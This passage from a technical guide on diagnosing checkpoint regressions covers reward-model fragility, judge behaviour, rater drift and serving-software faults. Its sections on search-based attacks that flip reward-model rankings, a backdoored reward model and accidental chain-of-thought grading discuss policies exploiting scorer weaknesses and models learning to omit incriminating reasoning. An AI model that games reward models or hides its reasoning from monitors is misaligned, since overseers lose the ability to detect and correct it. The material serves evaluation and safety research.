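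The synonym result suggests that a new checkpoint may get a lower reward for equally good content just because it words its answers differently. An input audit can't find this problem, since it can occur even when the scorer's inputs are correctly formatted. One way to test for it is to have a third model rewrite both checkpoints' responses in the same style and then score them again.

Zang and colleagues also tested the effect on training. They took ten of the reward models, five sensitive to such changes and five not, and used each to train one policy on clean text and another on altered text. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the policy trained on altered text did against the one trained on clean text, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Ten reward models are a small sample, but the result suggests that unstable scoring during training can cause a real regression.

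In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to pairs from RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models. The classifier model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the changes. A team choosing a reward model by its benchmark score could therefore have picked a different one after a small change in the text.

Some of these changes imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors and paraphrases, while others are deliberate tricks. One trick labels every line of the better program "bad" and every line of the worse one "good". Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own and reported its loss of accuracy from paraphrasing separately from the average loss over the other changes:

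| Type of task | Original accuracy | Drop from paraphrasing | Average drop from other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

The paraphrasing column is the better guide to what might happen by accident, because the last column mixes natural noise with tricks.

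In RewardBench's math pairs, the better answer always puts its result in a box and the worse one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to reward the box as well as correct mathematics. A new checkpoint that stopped using boxes could therefore score lower with such a model even if its answers were still correct.

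Training can reduce this sensitivity. Wu and colleagues penalized their reward model for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. With the penalty, the average accuracy drop on chat over all the changes was 7.9 points instead of 15.3, but accuracy on the original pairs was also about three points lower.

### Inputs searched for to cause failure

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures how often deliberate edits can make a reward model fail. It used only pairs that the model had ranked correctly. One method found the words that most affected the score and had GPT-4o rewrite them without changing the meaning, repeating this up to 15 times and stopping as soon as the ranking flipped. Another added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases.

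On a standard set of harmlessness comparisons, the search for paraphrases flipped 31% to 53% of the correctly ranked pairs across four reward models, and the added phrases flipped 27% to 76%. Other researchers had deliberately corrupted one of the four models during training, and adding a single trigger word to the prompt flipped 92.5% of its correct rankings.

Unlike the paraphrase results in *reWordBench*, these figures give the share of pairs for which a search found a failure, so they are weak evidence of how often an accidental change would cause one. An added warning may also be more than a superficial change, because a person could reasonably think less of an answer that includes a warning that it is unsafe.

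The results from searches are more relevant to reinforcement learning, which also favors whatever earns a high score. If average reward rises sharply during training while human preference does not, the policy may have found similar weaknesses in the reward model. A team comparing two finished checkpoints should measure the effect of its own input change on its own frozen outputs, rather than cite a 53% flip rate to explain away a drop in reward.

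### How judges respond to context and instructions

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges classify user prompts as safe or unsafe, with and without extra information. They found that how much changing a judge's instructions affects its verdicts depends on what information the judge already has.

On 194 English prompts that used recent slang or referred to recent events, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses unsafe prompts or flags safe ones. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Adding background information to a judge's prompt between two runs could therefore change the score by an amount that depends on the judge.

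Explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the terms without them. Irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop in F1 on either set, although verdicts changed on a minority of the prompts.

Alloula and colleagues then changed the definition of "unsafe" given to the judges. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed only about 5%. When the researchers removed the definition, the judges' accuracy stayed within about 0.02 of its usual level.

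The judges seem to have applied a standard they learned in training. When they had to sort the same texts into categories 1 and 2, with the same definitions but no mention of safety, they changed more than twice as many verdicts. So they could follow the definitions better than their safety verdicts suggested.

So a bug that drops the safety policy from a judge's prompt might leave the scores almost unchanged, and a log that contains the right policy doesn't prove that the judge followed it. To test whether the judge follows its instructions, the team can include responses for which the old and new instructions require opposite verdicts. These findings come from safe-or-unsafe classification, and judges may follow other instructions more closely. For instance, the harsher grading prompt described earlier lowered scores with the same judge and scale.

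### When training graders receive a model's reasoning

Giving a grader too much text can also be a fault. Researchers examine a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test. If a grader receives this reasoning during training and penalizes such statements, the model may learn to leave them out without learning to behave better. Developers who want the reasoning to stay informative therefore try to keep it out of the grader's input.

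In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had passed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and technology problems. In some cases, the reasoning also reached preference models (also called reward models). The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

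Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, the model solved math problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so it did not seem to be hiding information in the exact wording. That is somewhat reassuring about mathematics, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned to leave certain thoughts out.

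OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on reasoning, ran it over past training runs, and found a similar fault. It published its analysis in May 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, received an early draft and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

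OpenAI looked for an effect on the grader and on the trained models. Graders that received the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also tracked monitorability, or how well a reader can use the reasoning to detect what a model is doing, and found it fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on this measure, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

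In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately trained models with graders that received the reasoning. Most of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

Redwood Research mostly agreed that the fault had probably done little damage, but argued that the tests could miss a small or narrow effect. For example, if two graders without the reasoning already disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that access to the reasoning changes 1% of the scores. Even a weak pressure might matter over a very large training run.

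In a hypothetical case from the review, a model mentions a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts and gets a lower reward each time it does. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its general monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind.

OpenAI's staff replied that they thought the hypothetical case was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also edited the analysis to answer the reviewer's most important questions. The reviewer concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused, but noted that it would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting.

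The review also proposes a more informative measurement: the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would show how large the effect of the reasoning is compared with the usual spread of rewards.

A team can look for this fault by taking a finished attempt, replacing only the reasoning, and scoring both versions. If the two scores differ by more than repeated scores of the same input do, the reasoning is reaching the scorer. The scores may also match because the reasoning reaches the scorer but doesn't affect the score, so the team should also inspect the logged inputs.

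The number of inputs to inspect depends on how rare the fault is. If it affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.02% chance of missing it (0.92¹⁰⁰). If it affects 1.5%, the same sample has a 22% chance of missing it, and the team needs about 300 inputs to reduce that to 1%. Because Anthropic's error occurred in only three kinds of task, the team should also sample inputs from every training environment.

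## Checking what human raters are shown

Human raters, like reward models, can score only what they are given. If the rater context changes between two rounds of rating, a new checkpoint may score lower even when its responses are just as good.

If the rating page hides the system prompt, a checkpoint that follows instructions better can look less helpful. For example, a pharmacy chain might use a model to answer customers' questions, with a system prompt telling it never to give doses and to refer such questions to a pharmacist. When a customer asks how many painkillers they can take in a day, the old checkpoint ignores the system prompt and gives the usual maximum, while the new one follows it and gives the pharmacist's phone number. Raters who see only the question and the two answers will probably prefer the old checkpoint's answer, but they should prefer the new one's if they also see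 the system prompt.

Several other differences between rounds can have a similar effect:

| Change in the later round | A response that could lose marks |
|---|---|
| The page cuts earlier turns | "Take the second one", when the rater can't see the options |
| The page hides the system prompt | A refusal that the system prompt required |
| The page leaves out tool results or sources | A correct flight time that the rater can't verify |
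| The page shows raw text | A table that appears as rows of vertical bars |
| The instructions put helpfulness before safety | A refusal to help with something dangerous |
| Experts replace crowd workers | A fluent translation with subtle errors |
| The round takes place months later | An answer that seemed impressive before raters had used better models |

Like other pipeline faults, these changes are most misleading when they hurt one checkpoint more, for instance because only the new one writes tables.

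### Ratings with and without the conversation

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how much of a conversation raters need to see. They showed crowd workers the same replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations, with none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Three workers judged each reply in each condition. For relevance, they decided whether a recommended film met the user's request. For usefulness, they also saw the user's next message and rated the reply as very, somewhat or not useful.

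Workers who saw no earlier conversation were more likely to rate replies as relevant and as useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that these workers gave the system the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against it. For example, if a user asks for another film like the last one, almost any film looks reasonable to a rater who doesn't know what the last one was. If a team starts showing raters the full history in the second of two rounds, ratings could therefore fall even for identical responses.

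The study measured agreement between workers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more often than expected by chance.

| Earlier conversation shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
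| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| None, but with the user's original request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

More context helped workers agree on relevance. When they rated usefulness, the full conversation sometimes conflicted with the user's next message, and workers disagreed. For example, the system might suggest a film that the user had already seen, and the user might reply that they would watch it.

Two rounds of ratings may not be comparable even if raters agree well within each round. When raters saw the full conversation instead of none of it, 61% of replies kept the same relevance label, but only 15% kept the same usefulness label. Random choices among three labels would match about a third of the time, so the extra context seems to have shifted many usefulness ratings in a consistent direction. The sample is small, and the study had no ratings from the actual users, so we can't tell from it which condition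 gave the most accurate labels.

### Context that changes the responses too

Sometimes the missing context was never in the conversation. Someone who asks "Is coffee good for you?" may have high blood pressure, which a good answer would take into account. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write follow-up questions and answers that supply such details. The study then compared three pairs of models in three settings, with three people judging each of 100 examples per pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

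The table gives the majority verdicts in percent. It excludes examples without a clear majority.

| Models compared | Who received the details | First model preferred | Second model preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | Nobody | 40.2 | 48.8 | 11.0 |
| | Raters only | 40.9 | 50.5 | 8.6 |
| | Models and raters | 52.7 | 33.0 | 14.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | Nobody | 58.8 | 37.5 | 3.8 |
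| | Raters only | 45.9 | 36.5 | 17.6 |
| | Models and raters | 55.6 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | Nobody | 38.8 | 54.1 | 7.1 |
| | Raters only | 36.7 | 50.0 | 13.3 |
| | Models and raters | 49.4 | 34.5 | 16.1 |

Two of the three rankings reversed when both the raters and the models received the details and the models wrote new responses. The swings were about 28 and 30 points, each roughly twice its standard error. When only the raters received the details, the same model stayed ahead in every pair. Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9, but each lead has a standard error of about ten points, so the change could be chance. When judge models received the details, all three of their rankings reversed, even though the responses were unchanged.

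The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that rater context alone can reverse a human ranking. The raters who received the details also had to check first whether each response suited each detail, and this extra task may explain some of the change in their verdicts.

Product updates often change the information given to both the model and the raters. If a team starts giving both of them a user's details, it can't compare the new checkpoint's responses with old ones written without those details. It needs to regenerate the old checkpoint's responses with the details included.

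### When the earlier rating missed a real difference

If scores drop after raters start to see more context, the earlier round may have been the faulty one. In 2018, for example, a research team reported that its machine translation system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, but its raters had judged one sentence at a time.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators rate the same translations. Each rater saw a human and a machine translation of the same text, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The text was either a single sentence or a whole news article.

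When the raters judged how well translations of single sentences conveyed the meaning, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 comparisons (46%), not counting ties, which was not a significant preference either way (p = 0.244). For whole articles, they preferred the human version in 104 of 178 comparisons (58%), which was significant (p < 0.05).

One significant result and one nonsignificant result don't prove that context made the difference. But the two shares differ by about 13 points, roughly 2.5 times the standard error if the ratings are independent. The ratings probably aren't fully independent, because two raters judged each text, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

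Läubli and colleagues also looked for errors that only a reader of the whole article could notice. In one article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater might accept any one of these names in a single sentence, but a reader of the article would wonder whether they were different apps.

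A follow-up study supports the verdict on whole articles (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*). It found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine translations, a difference that raters had missed when they judged isolated sentences.

The same can happen with checkpoints. Suppose a new checkpoint ties with the old one when raters see single turns, but loses when they see whole conversations. Going back to the old single-turn page would hide the regression, but users would still encounter it, so the team should rate both checkpoints on the page that better matches what users see.

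### Instructions and rating software

Rating instructions often change during a project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with ratings from about 40 contractors. The contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A refusal to help with something dangerous could therefore lose a comparison in the training data and win the same comparison in the final evaluations.

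This change was deliberate, and it did not distort the final results, because the contractors rated every model under the same instructions. It would confound a comparison between a preference rate from an early round and one from the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues also changed the questions they asked raters. They first asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response was inappropriate for a customer assistant. A chart of "harmful responses" that covered the periods before and after this change would combine two different measurements.

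A change of rating software may matter less. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) had ten bilingual people rate 540 translations from 0 to 100, using their new program and an older one, Appraise. The raters switched programs after every three documents and saw different documents in each. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Translation model | Appraise | Pearmut |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91.9 ± 3.0 | 95.4 ± 2.0 |
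| B | 65.4 ± 5.9 | 68.9 ± 5.2 |
| C | 33.6 ± 4.9 | 33.4 ± 5.0 |

The models stayed in the same order, and no average moved by more than 3.5 points. The differences could all be due to chance, so the result gives some reassurance that changing the software need not change the ranking of very different models. But if a team compared two similar checkpoints by rating the old one in Appraise and the new one in Pearmut, a software effect of two or three points could look like a small improvement, and this study was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

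Zouhar and Kocmi also note that the order of items affects raters, and that random assignment can give a harsh rater more responses from one model. A simple precaution is to have each rater judge both checkpoints' responses to the same prompt.

### Different raters and different dates

Whether raters detect a small difference can depend on who they are. In their follow-up, Läubli and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank one human and two machine translations of 299 sentences. In scores derived from these rankings, the human translation led the better machine translation by 1.05 among the professionals and by 0.38 among the researchers, and only the professionals' result was statistically significant. With five raters, some of the difference between the groups may reflect individual taste, but a team that replaced experts with non-experts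 between rounds could easily miss a subtle regression.

Large differences between models are more likely to hold when the raters change. Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second group of contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the project's screening test. This group's preferences among the models were similar to those of the first group. But the largest InstructGPT model won about 85% of direct comparisons with the largest GPT-3 model, and successive checkpoints rarely differ that much.

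*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a 2021 finding that the same crowd-worker evaluation can give different results on different days of the week.

Raters' standards can rise over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. At that rate, the share would rise by more than eight points in half a year, and an unchanged model would seem to have gotten worse.

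Most of this trend was common to all the models. To remove the shared part, the study estimated each month's shift from pairs that excluded the model being corrected, then subtracted that shift. The correction worked well on average, reducing the average trend to 0.19 points a month, but three models still had a significant rise in bad votes and one had a significant fall.

Individual raters can also drift during a single project. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two researchers label 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which set of papers each use came from. To measure drift, the study showed each annotator 40 items from early in their batch again later, under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%, even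 though the text was the same.

One annotator found 11.5% of uses of the phrase in 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set. The two sets contained different examples, but this annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rates only within a set. They also kept some older papers in the later set, because how common a category is in a sample can affect how readily people apply it. Similarly, raters who see only excellent responses may start to mark down faults they would have ignored in a mixed batch.

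### The proposal about raters' state of mind

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another source of drift. Raters who work under sustained stress, perhaps after reading many descriptions of abuse, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper gives a simple model of what would follow. If raters are in this state for a share f of their ratings, and the state raises the probability of choosing a validating response by δ, the overall probability goes from p₀ to

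p = p₀ + fδ

If f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, a response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. Adding more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift, because it affects the average and not just the noise.

Shared conditions can also make the average less precise than the number of raters suggests. If raters work in groups of size n, and the correlation between ratings within a group is ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by

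1 + (n − 1)ρ

If 1,000 raters are in groups of 200 and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is 1,000 divided by 20.9, so their average rating is about as precise as that of 48 independent raters.

The paper shows only that these consequences follow from its assumptions. Its numbers are illustrative, it reports no rater data, and the evidence of psychological strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation. It also proposes a pilot study of model responses, which would test whether the predicted style can be measured reliably but not whether rater stress causes it.

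Rater stress is therefore worth checking, but it is not a good explanation for a drop without evidence. A team can record how long each rater has been working and how many distressing prompts they have recently seen, then test whether preferences change with either. If they do, rating both checkpoints in the same sessions will help but may not remove the problem, because raters who have come to favor validating responses would still favor whichever checkpoint produces more of them.

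### Auditing two rounds of ratings

The audit starts with what the raters saw. For each rating, the team should save the page as it appeared on the rater's screen, including the instructions, the order of the responses and the time. It can then compare the pages shown for the same prompts in the two rounds. A stored conversation is not enough, because the rating software may have cut or failed to display part of it. If the old pages no longer exist, the team may be able to recreate them from the software version and the instructions in the run record.

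Next, the team has the same raters judge the old checkpoint's frozen outputs and the new checkpoint's outputs in one round. Raters see both on the same page, in random order, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which response. In side-by-side comparisons, the software should also randomize which response appears on the left. Any change in raters, instructions or date then applies to both checkpoints, and the team can analyze the ratings with the paired method described earlier.

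Blind rating also requires removing clues such as a model's name. A distinctive style is harder to hide, so the team might ask raters afterward whether they could tell the checkpoints apart.

The round should include a few items that catch careless raters. Läubli and colleagues scrambled most of the words in one of two translations, leaving only the beginning and end intact. A rater who didn't prefer the unscrambled translation had probably not read both. One rater did poorly on these items, so Läubli and colleagues excluded that rater's ratings of whole documents and recruited a replacement.

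The comparison of saved pages comes first because rating the checkpoints together cannot correct a fault in the page raters see. If the page hides the pharmacy's system prompt, raters can consistently prefer the worse response.

If a full new round is too expensive, the team can have raters score a sample of the old outputs again. If the scores fall, something about the raters or the task has changed. Including some items twice in the new round shows how much scores vary by chance.

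For later rounds, the team should add anchor items, which are fixed responses that appear in every batch. *Who Drifted* uses a similar method to detect changes in a judge model. It selects items with fixed human labels before monitoring begins and keeps them out of the data used to calibrate the main test. A change in the system under test can't affect these items, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed. With human raters, a shift in the anchors' scores can come from the raters, the instructions, the page the raters see, or chance.

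The anchors should cover the main types of task and range in quality from poor to excellent. They should look like any other item and be numerous enough that raters don't remember them.

Suppose raters gave the old checkpoint's responses to 400 prompts an average of 5.2 out of 7 in March. In June, they gave the new checkpoint's responses to the same prompts an average of 4.8. Both rounds included the same 100 anchors:

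| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint's responses | 5.2 (old) | 4.8 (new) | −0.4 |
| Anchor items | 4.9 | 4.5 | −0.4 |

The adjusted difference between the checkpoints is

−0.4 − (−0.4) = 0

The anchors' scores fell as much as the checkpoint's, so the best estimate is that the new checkpoint is no worse. But both changes are uncertain. If their standard errors are 0.05 for the checkpoint and 0.08 for the anchors, the adjusted difference has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.08²), or about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to +0.18, so the team can rule out a real drop of 0.4 but not one of 0.1. With only 25 anchors, the interval would be about ±0.33, which would barely rule out the original drop.

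The subtraction also assumes that the change in rating affected the anchors and the new responses equally. If the June page stopped displaying tables properly and only the new checkpoint uses tables, the anchors' ratings won't reflect that part of the damage. The team can test the assumption by rating 100 of the old checkpoint's March responses again, mixed with the new checkpoint's responses to the same prompts. If both now average about 4.8, the subtraction was right. If the old responses still average 5.2, the anchors were a poor match for the test responses. The team should then read the responses with the largest differences alongside the saved pages to see whether the new checkpoint is worse or the page displayed its answers badly.

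## Checking the serving software and hardware

In the running example, generation accounted for two of the five points that the old checkpoint lost in the new pipeline. If the token IDs match and a lower length cap doesn't explain those two points, the next thing to check is the software and hardware that run the model. Even with the same weights and token IDs, probabilities differ slightly from one setup to another, and a fault can make them differ a lot.

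### Why the same input can give different text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and different chips and programs split these lists in different ways, which changes the rounding errors. The errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared two answers to one question at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.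 The answers diverged at that word, and the model then predicted every later token from different text.

Batch size is a common cause of differing outputs. A server handles several requests at once, and the number of requests can change how it splits the sums. This also changed the reward-model scores described earlier. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the time of day can affect an evaluation. Thinking Machines sent one request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but in a separate speed test these routines took 42 seconds to do work that otherwise took 26.

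Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition to parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines disputes this for ordinary text generation, because repeating the same batch on the same machine gives exactly the same result. If that is right, a team can make a run repeatable by controlling the batches, without slowing the chip by running one thread at a time.

Numerical precision determines how large the rounding errors are. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and zero in a 32-bit format. AIME has only 30 questions, so nine points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 math problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was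 1.04 points. Small errors have more chances to change a token when the reasoning is long. This model's average AIME response length varied by about 9,000 tokens between setups.

### Changed wording and changed scores

Most changes in the wording of a model's output don't affect the score. Verma switched between two programs for the attention calculation, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The switch changed the output on 39% to 55% of math prompts across three models, while rerunning one of the models with the same program changed it on only 0.86%. On 256 questions, that model scored 90.2% with one program and 92.6% with the other. With so few questions, that gap is too small to show that either program is better.

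Verma looked more closely at prefix caching, which saves time by reusing calculations when several requests begin with the same text. The table gives averages over five sets of 200 math questions, with caching turned off and then on:

| Model | Text changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
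| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

None of these score changes is larger than the usual variation between sets of questions. The evidence on batch size is weaker. In one test, a batch of eight changed a Qwen3-8B response at its 58th token, but the change did not recur in repeated tests. Verma did not measure the effect on scores.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, counted changed scores on a much larger set of 25,282 questions. They started from Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM on eight H100 GPUs and changed one thing at a time:

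| Change | Questions scored differently | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same command again) | 1.31% | +0.02 points |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 points |
| Older A100 GPUs | 2.73% | +0.14 points |
| Transformers library instead of vLLM | 2.76% | +0.08 points |
| Model converted to an 8-bit format | 8.71% | +0.04 points |
| Attention and its stored values in 8 bits | 9.03% | −0.79 points |

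The last two rows have nearly the same number of changed questions, but only the last has a real loss. As with the reruns described earlier, what matters is the direction of the changes. If b questions went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, and the model is no worse, each changed question is like a coin toss. With n = b + c, the chance of at least b losses is

p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

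where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls by one point. If 20 questions got worse and 10 got better, p is about 0.05. If 55 got worse and 45 got better, p is about 0.18, so the same drop is weaker evidence. For the last row of the table, p is about 0.00002.

This test detects a loss but doesn't identify its cause. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B in vLLM, its accuracy was 17.70%, compared with 57.15% for the original. A spot check of the same weights in the Transformers library showed a much smaller drop, which suggested that most of the loss came from a bug in vLLM rather than from the compressed weights.

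### One checkpoint in six programs

Inference engines also have default settings, and these can do far more damage than rounding. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models in five engines and in Transformers, which served as the reference. They used the same weights, the same type of GPU, temperature zero and one request at a time, and applied the chat template themselves so that no engine could alter it. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored as follows on GSM8K, the grade-school math test that Verma also used:

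| Software | Score |
|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% |
| vLLM | 78.32% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% |
| SGLang | 78.24% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% |
| Ollama | 61.87% |

Verma cites this as a range of 16.60 points across five engines, but that range includes the reference library, which has the top score. The five engines alone span 16.45 points.

Two defaults explain most of Ollama's result. It added a BOS token to the finished prompt, even with the setting that should have left the prompt unchanged, and removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. This suits arithmetic poorly because a solution has to repeat its numbers, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. Together, the two gains exceed the whole gap, so the faults must partly overlap. LMDeploy also added a BOS token,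 and removing it brought the score to 78.24%.

Only a log of the token IDs that the engine itself passed to the model would have shown the extra token.

A team could easily mistake these faults for a problem with one checkpoint, because some models don't show them. All three Qwen3 models in the study scored within 0.4 points of the same result in every program. The smallest model's template, for example, uses no BOS token, and removing the repetition penalty did not change its score. A team that tested a new engine on such a model would not have found the faults.

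After correcting the defaults, Pape and colleagues still found smaller differences that followed no pattern. Turning off prefix caching raised the distilled model's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.54 points (seven questions) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points (one question) in llama.cpp. Differences of this size can reverse a close ranking, but they are no reason to prefer one program over another. The success rate of attempts to make the distilled model answer harmful requests also varied between programs, by 8.9 points.

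### Failed requests that count as wrong answers

Outside hosting companies add another layer of software. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. It retried a failed request up to three times and then scored it as wrong. Every model's score varied with the host, though by different amounts. Apart from the lost effort setting described earlier, the causes included these:

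| What happened | How it can look in the results |
|---|---|
| The host refused requests because too many arrived at once | The model got those questions wrong |
| The response came back empty or cut off, below the cap | The model gave up partway |
| The host enforced a lower token limit than it advertised | The model is weak on questions that need long reasoning |
| The response took longer than ten minutes | The same |

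Measuring each host's truncation rate would reveal the third fault. Some hosts were unusable for certain models. For example, GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, so Epoch AI dropped the hosts that allowed fewer.

Scoring errors as failures made sense here because Epoch AI wanted to compare the hosts. For the model scores it publishes, it normally makes sure no errors remain.

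Failures are harder to find if the evaluation program stores them as ordinary responses. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) tested how often small models could write a valid tool call. Ollama rejected the requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before either model ran, because their templates were not marked as supporting tools. After its retries failed, the evaluation program saved a generic error message as the model's response. A simple count then gave both models 0%. When the tools were put in the prompt as plain text, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 made valid calls 100% of the time and Phi-3 did so 38% of the time.

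The refusal was the engine's policy. vLLM refused the request by default for every model that Tang and Zheng tried, while llama.cpp ran the same request on the same weights. SGLang accepted the request but returned the tool call as plain text. A team that changed engines between two checkpoints could therefore see tool use collapse or suddenly appear.

The team should save the error code with each response and report separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers, empty or unreadable responses, and failed requests. Suppose 60 of 1,000 requests fail and the model answers 658 of the other 940 correctly. Its score is 70% if failures are left out, or 65.8% if they count as wrong. Neither figure is safe to use on its own. Leaving out requests the server refused is usually harmless because refusals affect questions roughly at random, but leaving out timeouts has the same drawback as leaving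 out truncated responses. It is better to rerun the failed requests until they succeed.

### Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the best-documented case of users mistaking serving faults for a worse model. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In early August, users began to report worse responses, which at first looked like the usual complaints. By late August there were enough reports for Anthropic to investigate, and it found three separate faults.

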